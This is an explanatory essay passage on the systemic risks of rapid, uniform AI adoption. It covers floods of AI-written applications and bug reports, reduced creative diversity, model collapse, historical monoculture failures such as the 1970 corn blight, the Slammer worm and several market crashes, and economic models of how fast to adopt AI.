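AI can also add to a shared resource. Some editors of the Korean Wikipedia, which is much smaller than the English one, use WikiVault, a tool that relies on a language model. Four weeks after an edit with the tool, existing articles were about 2.6 times as long as they would otherwise have been and had about twice as many views, according to *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026). The estimate for views is very uncertain, and longer articles are not necessarily more accurate. But a small community with many gaps to fill can probably gain more from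 AI than one whose articles are already long.

### More to read

AI makes it quicker to write an application, an answer or a report, but somebody still has to read it. Suppose 100 people each apply for 10 of 100 jobs, so each employer receives 10 applications on average. If each person uses AI to apply for 50 jobs instead, each employer receives an average of 50, but the same number of people get hired because there are still only 100 jobs. At six minutes per application, an employer's reading time grows from one hour to five. An employer who has only an hour must either ignore 40 applicants or spend just over a minute on each of the 50.

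No applicant can solve this alone. If employers choose at random, someone who goes back to sending ten applications while everyone else sends fifty gets a fifth as many offers as the others.

Applications can also become less informative. Writing a letter for a particular job used to take effort, and strong candidates were often more willing to put in that effort. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, and that 80% of strong applicants but only 20% of weak ones write such a letter. An employer who picks at random from those who wrote one gets a strong candidate 80% of the time. Once AI lets everyone send one, that chance drops to 50%, even though every letter is now as good as the best ones used to be.

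*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, and measured how closely each one matched the job. It found that employers were willing to pay noticeably more for workers who sent closely matched applications before language models, but not afterwards. The paper then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

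Employers can look for other evidence. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied a freelance platform that introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access got more replies. But across the platform, the link between how well a letter matched the job and whether it got a reply weakened by about half, and employers paid more attention to past work. That response is sensible, but it probably makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

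The volunteers who maintain curl, a free program that phones, cars and servers use to transfer data, had a similar problem with reports of security flaws. From 2019, the project paid people who found real flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* in January 2026 that the share of reports that were genuine had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025. The volunteers therefore had to check at least 20 reports on average to find one real flaw, up from about seven. Many of the false reports were written with AI and described nonexistent flaws confidently and at length.

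Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of that month to discourage careless ones, but careful researchers lost their reward too. Some of them also use AI. In autumn 2025, one sent curl a list of suspected flaws found with AI tools, which led to dozens of fixes. A ban on AI would have blocked that list along with the careless reports. Even accurate reports take time to deal with, as the surge of software fixes in November 2026 showed.

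Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT within a week of the model's release. English Wikipedia decided to ban text from language models in March 2026, after a debate that Reeves and colleagues describe as long and sometimes heated. Such bans are hard to enforce because nobody can reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote a text. After ChatGPT appeared, Stack Overflow users who had mostly asked questions began to post more answers. Their answers increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

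### Better stories that are more alike

AI can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more similar. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write a story of about eight sentences on a set subject, such as an adventure at sea. One group worked alone, another could get one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five. About 600 other people then rated the stories.

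Readers judged stories by writers offered five AI ideas to be 8.1% more novel than stories written without AI, and 9% more useful, a measure that included suitability for publication. Writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test gained the most, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing. But stories written with one AI idea were 10.7% more similar to each other than stories written without AI. The 10.7% is a change in a similarity score, so it doesn't mean that a tenth of all variety disappeared.

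This is the same kind of trap as the hiring algorithm in the third section. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* explains that writers who learn that AI raises ratings have good reason to use it, but each new user makes the whole collection of stories a little less varied. Authors competing for readers see the higher ratings, while the loss of variety affects people who read many of the stories.

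Later research gives mixed results. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed five experiments and found that ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. In one task, to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine ChatGPT users independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) found instead that when people saw many AI ideas, the group's ideas became more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative. In the experiment, more than 800 people suggested unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing earlier suggestions, some of them from AI.

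The difference may come from how people encountered the AI. Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for an idea and could build their story on it, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants saw AI suggestions mixed with other people's and then had to think of their own. The model also matters. In an earlier experiment by Padmakumar and He, essays became more alike when people wrote with a model trained to follow instructions, but not when they wrote with the version without that training.

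Researchers have measured a loss of variety in several laboratory tasks, but not in every experimental design. These results don't by themselves show that novels, advertisements or scientific ideas are becoming more alike, because people outside a laboratory use different models, write their own prompts and often compete to stand out.

### Training on model output

AI models learn from text that people publish, and a growing share of that text now comes from AI. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that models can degrade when each one trains on the output of the one before. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output becomes narrow and repetitive. In one of Shumailov and colleagues' tests, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits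 with differently coloured tails by the ninth model.

Rare cases disappear by chance. Suppose a collection of 1,000 medical reports contains one report of a certain rare disease. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new reports, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning that disease. There is a 37% chance that none of them does. If that happens, and the next model trains only on the new reports, it will have no examples of the disease to learn from and can't reintroduce it.

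If the collection started with 100 such diseases, about 63 would be left after one round, 27 after five and 16 after ten. A common illness found in half the reports would typically still appear in 45–55% of them after ten rounds. Someone who checked only the common illnesses could easily conclude that the tenth model was nearly as good as the first.

In this example, the developer discards the original reports after the first round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) disputes this assumption. New text on the internet mostly adds to the old text rather than replacing it. If the developer keeps the 1,000 original reports, every rare disease stays in the training data.

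The mathematics is simplest in linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to data. Let E be the first model's average squared error, and suppose every round produces the same amount of data. If each model's output replaces the previous data, the error of the nth model is nE. If all the data accumulate, the error is at most

E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, and the square of that share is 1/n². Adding these squares over ten batches gives the tenth model an error of at most 1.55E with accumulation, compared with 10E with replacement. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with models of text, images and molecules. Shumailov and colleagues had earlier seen much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

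*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) uses "collapse" to mean a lasting error that doesn't grow from one model to the next, so its result doesn't contradict this. It proves that such collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Even one synthetic example in a thousand can stop a model from improving, as *Context Collapse* summarises the result. Suppose a disease causes 10% of fevers, but AI-written text implies 8%. If 1% of the training data comes from AI, the model's estimate settles at 9.98%, and collecting more data in the same proportions won't correct it.

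Much of the dispute over model collapse comes from different uses of the term, as *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues. Some researchers mean errors that grow without limit, while others mean any lasting disadvantage compared with training on real data alone. Keeping the original data generally prevents the first problem but not the second. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some kinds of model can collapse badly in the first sense even when the original data are kept.

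By 2026, there was little disagreement that replacing all real training data with synthetic data eventually causes model collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that this happens however large each batch is, and that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. Developers have good reason not to replace all their data, and they can filter out poor synthetic text. The leading models kept improving quickly through 2026, so any collapse has not been severe enough to stop them from improving. The claim that model collapse damages public information is therefore an inference from theory and small experiments.

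Keeping old data protects only what people have already written down. If nobody publicly discusses an obscure fault in a new programming tool, there is no public record of it to keep. AI models can learn about the tool in other ways, such as by reading its manual or running the code. They can also learn from users' private conversations, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that those belong to the company that runs the chatbot. The company's next model might learn about the fault from them, but rival models and people searching the web could not.

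## What happened when earlier technologies spread fast?

Several earlier technologies failed many of their users at once, but how fast people adopted them explains little of the damage. The damage depended more on whether users shared a weakness and whether they had an alternative.

### The corn blight of 1970

In 1970, a fungal disease called southern corn leaf blight, together with drought in some areas, cut the US corn harvest by about 15%. The blight spread so widely because most of the corn had the same inherited weakness. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* estimates the share at 85–90%.

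The weakness came from a labour-saving way of producing seed. Seed companies make hybrid corn by planting two inbred lines side by side and letting one pollinate the other. Workers used to pull the tassels, the male flowers, off every seed-bearing plant so that it couldn't pollinate itself. Then breeders adopted a type of corn, discovered in the 1940s, that produces no working pollen. This trait comes from the plant's cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, and is inherited only from the mother. Most genes are in the nucleus, so companies could cross many different lines and still give every hybrid the same cytoplasm, known as Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Breeders put it into more and more lines during the 1960s, according to *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*, a study of the fungus and its relatives.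 A farmer who planted several hybrids to spread the risk would usually have planted Texas cytoplasm in all of them.

Plant scientists had some warning. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, reports that the new strain of the fungus appeared in the Philippines in 1961. In Wisconsin, two researchers noticed that seed-bearing plants with Texas cytoplasm were badly blighted, while the pollinating plants beside them were nearly healthy. They planted lines that were genetically identical apart from the cytoplasm, and only those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible, according to a history from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). In the spring of 1970, the Illinois scientist Art Hooker warned that most of the country's corn was "uniformly susceptible". Companies had harvested that year's seed the previous autumn, so it was too late to change it, as Shike recounts in *When the Corn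 Died*.

The disease moved through the southeastern states between late February and June. Damp winds carried its spores north, and by late August it had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario.

Most estimates put the loss at about 15%, though they use different baselines. Bauer's shortfall of about 700 million bushels is 15% of the 4.8 billion that forecasters had expected. Pataky (2020), in *The Corn Blight of 1970*, finds that the average yield fell 16% from the year before. Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) compares each county's yield with its trend since 1950 and finds a loss of about 15%. None of these calculations separates the blight from the drought, so the blight alone may have caused a somewhat smaller loss. Shike's estimate of 25% is much higher than the others.

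The loss was much smaller than the vulnerable share of the crop because the fungus also needed warm, damp weather. Many fields produced almost nothing, but yields in the northern and western Corn Belt were normal or good. If all the losses fell on corn with Texas cytoplasm, that corn lost about a sixth of its expected yield on average. The country still harvested roughly 85% of the expected crop, and prices rose. By the first section's test, the blight had a common cause and affected people who had never chosen the seed, but it reduced the corn supply without stopping it.

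Recovery took two years and depended partly on luck. In 1971, seed companies had enough resistant or partly resistant seed for about half the crop, and sent a larger share of it to the hardest-hit areas. The fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier than in 1970. But the outcome was mild, which Bauer attributes mainly to a cool, dry summer, and yields reached a record. By the 1972 planting season, the new strain was no longer a problem. Companies had gone back to pulling tassels, which they could do because they still knew the method and still had plants with ordinary cytoplasm.

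*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) describes the disaster as the unlucky result of a reasonable improvement, though textbooks often blame breeders. It puts the loss at about $8 billion in today's money. Bad luck can fairly explain why a fungus arrived that attacked this one trait, but not why nearly nine-tenths of the crop had it. Each company had used the trait to save on labour, and none had much reason to ask how many of its rivals were doing the same.

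### The Slammer worm

Computer worms can spread much faster than a fungus. On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). It infected at least 75,000 computers, all running Microsoft's database program SQL Server or a smaller version of it. Microsoft had released a fix about six months earlier, but the owners of these computers had not installed it.

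Slammer spread quickly because it was small enough to fit in a single message, so an infected computer could send copies to random addresses without waiting for replies. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for each address to answer. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that the number of machines infected with Slammer at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, while Code Red infections took about 37 minutes to double. At those rates, Slammer could go from one machine to 75,000 in a little over two minutes, and Code Red would need about 11 hours to reach the 359,000 machines it infected. In practice, Slammer slowed after the first few minutes because its own traffic had clogged the network.

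That traffic also did most of the damage, since the worm contained no instructions to delete or steal anything. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, lost the use of their data-entry terminals. Within an hour, many network managers were blocking the worm's messages. This reduced the congestion, but almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Blocking was unusually easy because Slammer used a channel that carried little other traffic. If it had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm did.

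Code Red spread more slowly than Slammer but probably infected more machines. It had more computers to attack, while Slammer gave people less time to respond. Moore and colleagues also point out that speed makes less common software a target. Slower worms were unlikely to find 20,000 vulnerable machines scattered across the internet, but one as fast as Slammer could infect them all in under an hour.

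### The dispute over Microsoft

Eight months after Slammer, seven security experts warned in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that the world's dependence on Windows was a danger to society. The paper cites a market estimate that Windows made up 94% of the operating systems and similar software sold to American consumers in 2002. The experts argued that spare computers protect a company against random faults, but not against an attack that works on every machine it owns. They wanted governments to "break the monoculture" and reduce Microsoft's power to lock in customers.

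The argument soon became political. The trade association that published the report had already campaigned against Microsoft in competition cases. The day after publication, the consulting company @Stake, which did business with Microsoft, fired its chief technology officer, Daniel Geer. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003) complained that a potentially valuable study had become a tool in a fight between Microsoft's supporters and opponents.

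Slammer, one of the report's examples, only partly supports its case. The worm could infect only computers with a particular database program, which most Windows users didn't have, and its traffic disrupted networks regardless of what software they ran. The Morris worm of 1988 is better evidence that varied software limits a worm's spread. It could attack only certain versions of the Unix operating system, so it reached a few thousand machines on a network of more than fifty thousand.

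Variety also has drawbacks that the analogy with farming leaves out. Suppose a company can run either one operating system or three, and attackers have a 10% chance of breaking into each system in a given year, independently of the others. With one system, the chance that everything goes down is 10%. With three, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that attackers get into at least one rises to 27%. Any secret stored on all three is therefore much more likely to be stolen. The company also has to install three sets of security updates and employ people who understand each system.

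Microsoft adopted one form of variety while keeping its market share. In 2006, it announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code in memory, so that an attack written for one computer might fail on the next. Geer felt "total vindication", according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report with Geer, still called monoculture dangerous in *Software Monoculture* (2010), but by then he thought it was even more important to protect the systems already in use.

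Both men's later views seem right. A common program can be safe enough if its maker finds and fixes flaws quickly, and small differences between copies can stop one attack from working everywhere. But neither measure would have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, because the fault came in an official update.

### Three market crashes

Stock-market investors can create a shared weakness by following the same rule. The classic example is portfolio insurance, which became popular with American pension funds in the 1980s. Following a computer model, a fund sold stock-index futures, contracts whose price follows the stock market, whenever shares fell. This limited the fund's losses as long as other investors were willing to buy.

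Suppose insured funds sell $2 billion of futures for every 1% that the market falls, and every $1 billion of sales pushes the market down by 0.3%. Bad news that lowers prices by 5% then causes $10 billion of sales and a further fall of 3%, which causes more sales. The total fall is 5%/(1 − 0.6), or 12.5%. If half as many funds used the strategy, the total would be about 7%. Even if each fund's model were sensible, the protection would fail because too many funds were using it.

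On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day fall. A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady reported in 1988 that funds using portfolio insurance held $60–90 billion of shares. The market had fallen the week before, and according to their models, the funds should have responded by selling at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion by the weekend. Other traders could guess that the funds would sell the rest, and tried to sell first. On the day of the crash, the funds sold about $4 billion of futures, more than 40% of the volume not traded by market makers.

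The Brady commission blamed much of the fall on this mechanical selling, along with sales by a few mutual funds. The economist Richard Roll replied in 1988 that share prices had also collapsed in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance, often by more than in the United States. The strategy probably made the American crash worse, but it can't have been the main reason markets fell around the world. The Dow took about two years to return to its earlier peak, and no recession followed.

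In August 2007, a shared strategy seems to have mattered more. Quantitative funds used computers to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against, and many had built similar portfolios. If one large fund had to close its positions quickly, it would sell the shares it owned, lowering their prices, and buy back the shares it had bet against, raising theirs. The other funds would lose on both sides and might then have to close their positions too, even though nothing had changed at the companies.

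Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed this explanation for the funds' unprecedented losses in the week of 6 August. They suspected that the first sale was forced, perhaps after a margin call. A strategy they simulated lost nearly 7% in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. In a follow-up study with transactions data, Khandani and Lo (2011) identified a 45-minute burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They also found signs that market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell, began withdrawing money on 8 August. This evidence fits the theory well but is indirect, because Khandani and Lo worked from simulated portfolios rather than the funds' own records. They call their conclusions conjectures.

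The flash crash of 6 May 2010 had more to do with how trading programs reacted to each other than with a shared strategy. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced it to one investor's order to sell $4.1 billion of futures. The program that carried out the order aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

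The crash spread to individual shares when many firms' automated systems paused at about the same time. The firms had programmed them to pause when prices moved sharply, which protected each firm but left the market short of buyers. The Dow fell by about 9% at its lowest point and recovered most of the loss within half an hour, helped by a five-second halt in futures trading. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had made it worse. US prosecutors charged a trader in London with placing deceptive orders that day, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

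The inquiries found that firms behaved alike in all three crashes, but differed on how much this mattered. It was probably the main cause of the quantitative funds' losses, while its contribution to the 1987 crash is disputed. In 2010, the shared behaviour was mostly that firms followed similar safety rules.

### Social media

Something went wrong in the farming, software and finance cases, but social media may have left many users worse off while working as its makers intended.

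Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If other students stayed on the platform, users wanted on average $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. Economists would normally take this as a measure of how much the platforms benefit users. But users were willing to pay $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

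The answers are consistent if the worst option is to leave alone and miss the jokes, news and invitations that friends still share. If everyone left TikTok, students would have nothing to miss and little reason to go back, unlike the firms in the earlier automation example. A joint exit might therefore last if someone could organise it. The study covers only students and a four-week break, and people may value a permanent exit differently.

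The best evidence on the effect of social media's arrival comes from Facebook, which opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then at other colleges in stages. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges still without it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the median to worse mental health than about 53% of students. This was about a fifth of the estimated effect of losing a job. Further tests suggested that students felt worse because they compared themselves unfavourably with others.

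This result describes an early version of Facebook, which students used mostly on computers, and the harm to the average student was small. The result is credible because some colleges got access later than others, which gave the researchers a comparison group. ChatGPT opened to most of the world on the same day, so a similar study of AI would be much harder.

### Widespread technologies that caused no disaster

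Hybrid corn spread faster than the cytoplasm that later made it vulnerable. In the late 1930s, Iowa farmers increased the share of their corn land planted with hybrids from less than a tenth to about nine-tenths in about five years. Hybrids raised yields, and no comparable epidemic followed for three decades.

Other crops have stayed uniform for a long time without a collapse. The US National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* reports that in 1969, nine or fewer varieties covered at least half the land planted with each of twelve American crops, out of thirteen listed. Two varieties of peas covered 96% of the land planted with peas. The Council also notes that rubber trees in Africa and Southeast Asia were susceptible to a leaf disease from their native Amazon, but it had not yet reached them.

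Variety does not guarantee safety either. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, yet an imported fungus nearly wiped them out because almost all of them were susceptible to it. The Council calls such cases unusual. The AI models in an earlier section also made the same mistakes despite coming from different companies. To protect a system, variety has to be in the particular trait that an attack or fault exploits, and people may be unable to identify that trait beforehand.

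Sharing a technology also has benefits. The internet works because every computer on it follows the same basic rules for sending data. Users of a popular program can easily find help. Uniformity also sped up recovery from the corn blight, because once experiments had identified Texas cytoplasm as the problem, every seed company could use the same solution. If each company had used a different source of sterility, a single fungus would probably have done less damage, but scientists might have had several smaller problems to solve.

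### Why a list of disasters can't give a probability

People remember and study technologies that failed, so any collection of historical cases will contain too many disasters. Suppose 200 technologies have spread widely, 150 with one design shared by all users and 50 with a variety of designs. If 4% of each kind end in disaster, uniformity makes no difference to the risk, but six of the eight disasters will involve uniform technologies. A historian who studies only the disasters may therefore conclude that uniformity is dangerous. To avoid this mistake, the historian would also have to count the 192 technologies that did not end in disaster, and nobody has a list of those.

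The corn blight's fame may have misled people in the same way. In Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012), a reader describes showing an audience a chart of changes in American corn yields with the dates removed, and nobody could pick out 1970. The drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 left larger dips. Another reader asks why, if uniformity is so dangerous, this is the only well-known case in recent history.

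The blog responds that national averages hide severe local losses, and that the weather can't explain the whole dip in 1970. There is also at least one similar case, an epidemic of Victoria blight in oats described in the study of fungal genomes. It too came after breeders introduced a gene that made the crop susceptible. These two epidemics show that the mechanism is real, but not how often it operates.

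A record without disasters is weak evidence of safety too. Suppose 30 uniform technologies have spread without a disaster. If each had a 10% chance of causing one, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing none. Such a record would make risks well above 10% unlikely, but it could not rule out a risk of 5%, which would be high for something a whole economy depends on. Past cases are also imperfect guides to AI because the technologies differ so much. They are most useful for showing how a shared failure develops and what shortens it.

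### Speed or uniformity?

It is easy to confuse how fast people adopt a technology with how fast a failure spreads once it starts. The table compares both speeds with what users shared.

| Case | Adoption | What users shared | Trigger | Harm | Failure and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn with Texas cytoplasm | About a decade | An inherited weakness | New strain of fungus, damp weather | Harvest about 15% below expectations | Spread over months; recovery took two years |
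| SQL Server and Slammer | Under three years from the 2000 version's release | An unrepaired flaw | A worm | At least 75,000 infected machines, clogged networks | Spread in minutes; blocking began within an hour |
| Portfolio insurance | Several years | A rule to sell as prices fell | A falling market | Dow down 22.6% in a day | Fell in hours; prices took about two years to recover |
| Quantitative funds | Many years | Similar portfolios | Probably one forced sale | Unprecedented losses at similar funds | Fell in days; many prices recovered within the week |
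| Flash crash | Many years | Automatic pauses | One large order | Dow down about 9% | Fell in minutes; mostly recovered in half an hour |
| Facebook at colleges | About two years | One social network | Ordinary use | Slightly worse mental health on average | Gradual; no clear recovery |

Technologies that spread faster didn't consistently do more harm. Facebook spread quickly and did modest average harm in its first years, while Texas cytoplasm took about a decade to become nearly universal and led to a huge loss. Almost every sudden failure involved a common weakness, even when people weren't using the same product. The quantitative funds, for example, had separate programs and owners but held similar shares.

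Uniformity therefore better explains how many people a failure can reach, while its speed better explains whether anyone can intervene. Slammer spread too fast for network managers to stop it by hand, whereas seed companies had months to grow resistant seed. A quick failure can still be easier to repair than a slow one if it leaves little lasting damage, as the flash crash showed.

Adoption speed matters indirectly, because it affects how many people have a technology before its flaws come to light. Suppose 5% of firms use a new tool and a hidden flaw takes five years to surface. On the logistic curve from the first section, with a growth rate r of 0.5 per year, 39% of firms would be using the tool when the flaw surfaced. If r were 1, 89% would. The slower rate would therefore more than halve the number of firms exposed.

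Time helps only if people act on what they learn. The new corn fungus appeared in the Philippines nine years before the American epidemic, and Slammer's victims had about six months to install a free patch, but in both cases too few of the people at risk acted before the failure.

The long recovery from the corn blight would have taken even longer if seed companies had lost the plants and skills they needed to produce seed the old way. A firm that replaces a whole department with an AI tool may be unable to go back to its old way of working. If the tool fails at thousands of firms in the same week, they will all try to hire the few people who remember how to do the work.

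## Would slower or more varied adoption lower the risk?

Slower adoption lowers the risk if people use the extra time to find and fix faults. Using more varied systems also lowers it if they fail at different times and on different cases, but neither condition is guaranteed.

### What a delay buys

Suppose an AI product has a hidden fault, which its maker finds 24 months after adoption reaches 1% of firms. On the logistic curve from the first section, the ratio of users to non-users starts here at 1 to 99 and doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles every 12 months, it is 4 to 99 when the fault is found, and about 4% of firms are exposed. If it doubles every six months, about 14% are exposed, and if it doubles every three months, about 72% are.

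This assumes that the speed of adoption does not affect when the maker finds the fault, which might be true if engineers were working through a list of tests. But many faults are found through use. If a fault surfaces after a fixed total amount of use, faster adoption also means it is found sooner, and the difference in exposure shrinks. The last column of the table sets that amount to the total use after 24 months at the middle speed.

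| Ratio of users to non-users doubles every | Exposed if found after 24 months | Exposed if found after a fixed amount of use |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4% | 8%, in month 37 |
| 6 months | 14% | 14%, in month 24 |
| 3 months | 72% | 25%, in month 15 |

Some faults expose the same number of firms however quickly a product spreads. If attackers ignore a product until a fifth of firms use it, slow adoption only postpones the attack. Slow adoption also helps little if nobody looks for the fault, because even the slowest of these three curves reaches 91% after ten years without interruption.

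Slower adoption also means losing some of the tool's benefits. Among 1,000 firms, the fastest curve produces about 5,500 firm-months of use before the fault is discovered at 24 months, and the slowest about 500. The slowest curve therefore spares about 680 firms from the fault but gives up nearly 5,000 firm-months of use. For the firms themselves, that is worthwhile only if the harm to each exposed firm outweighs about seven months of the tool's benefits. A chatbot that occasionally garbles an email would do far less harm than that. A fault that stopped a country's payments could easily justify the delay, because most of the harm would fall on people outside those firms.

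### A model in which waiting is best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly a society should adopt a more productive technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either the old technology or the new one, whose productivity grows faster. The new technology has a probability μ of leading to a "disaster", in which it proves to have very harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. It then causes damage in every sector that uses the new technology, and each of those sectors has a probability η of being unable to switch back to the old one.

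People learn about the danger simply by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so the belief μ falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

A sector should switch when this year's gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. If both technologies suit the sector equally well, the condition is

Q_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

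Here Q_O and Q_N are the yearly output from the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the model's discount rate. The damage is δ times the new technology's output. The bracket adds the old output that a stuck sector permanently loses to the damage beyond what the new technology still produces.

Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance of getting stuck. Take a sector that would gain $10 million a year from switching and lose $3 billion if it got stuck. Its expected loss at the start is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × $3 billion, or $15 million a year, so it should wait. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to 13% and the expected loss is just under $10 million a year, so it should switch.

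On the best adoption path, sectors with less to lose switch earlier, so adoption is gradual. The table applies the formula to the paper's two cases, in which the new technology grows 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points a year faster than the old one. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Best adoption, 0.6 points faster | Best adoption, 1.8 points faster |
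|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

After the first couple of decades, the better technology should spread more slowly, partly because the damage grows with the technology's power. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a delay now loses relatively little of it. This holds only if the damage is larger than the technology's own output. If the damage is smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

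The dates deserve little weight. Acemoglu and Lensman set the 20% risk by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and they assumed the average wait of 20 years before a disaster appears. In their faster-growth case, the technology grows at 3.8% a year and the discount rate is 4%, and the model's best level of adoption falls towards zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. The dates depend just as much on the speed of learning. If a coming disaster took two years to appear on average instead of 20, the same formula would allow full adoption in under 12 years in the slower-growth case, instead of a little over 40. So anything that reveals faults sooner shortens the wait for full adoption, a conclusion that seems more reliable than any of the dates.

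In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms left to themselves adopt AI too early because they ignore the damage that falls on others. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Their example is AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax equal to the harm that firms ignore would correct the timing, but it would have to differ by sector, since a uniform tax can't change the order. A simpler rule would bar the most dangerous sectors from adopting AI until a set date and leave the rest free to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind always improves on having none, although a regulator would need to know which sectors are dangerous.

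They compare this approach to the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure. Those duties are not yet slowing adoption. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### When people learn only by using it

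In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a society that used no AI would learn about its dangers as fast as one that used it everywhere. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed that assumption and got a different answer. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

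Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, also does damage of 3 per period. If people have no chance to learn whether AI is harmful, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below a third. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period when both periods count equally. The figures are calculated from the model's payoff equations because one threshold printed in the 2024 draft has the wrong sign.

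| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If AI has a 45% chance of being harmful, a full trial loses 0.35 on average in the first period. But the trial shows for certain whether AI is harmful, and the 55% chance of gaining 1 in the second period is worth 0.55 on average, which outweighs the loss. If adoption can't be undone, fairly optimistic people should hold back somewhat, while mild pessimists should try AI more than they otherwise would.

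Which assumption is right depends on the fault. CrowdStrike's engineers could have found their missing 21st value in a laboratory, without involving customers. Gans points out that laboratory tests are weaker when AI interacts with human behaviour, because they can miss what happens after everybody has adjusted. Many of the harms in earlier sections emerge this way. For example, testing a chatbot on one job applicant would not reveal that employers would soon receive five times as many applications.

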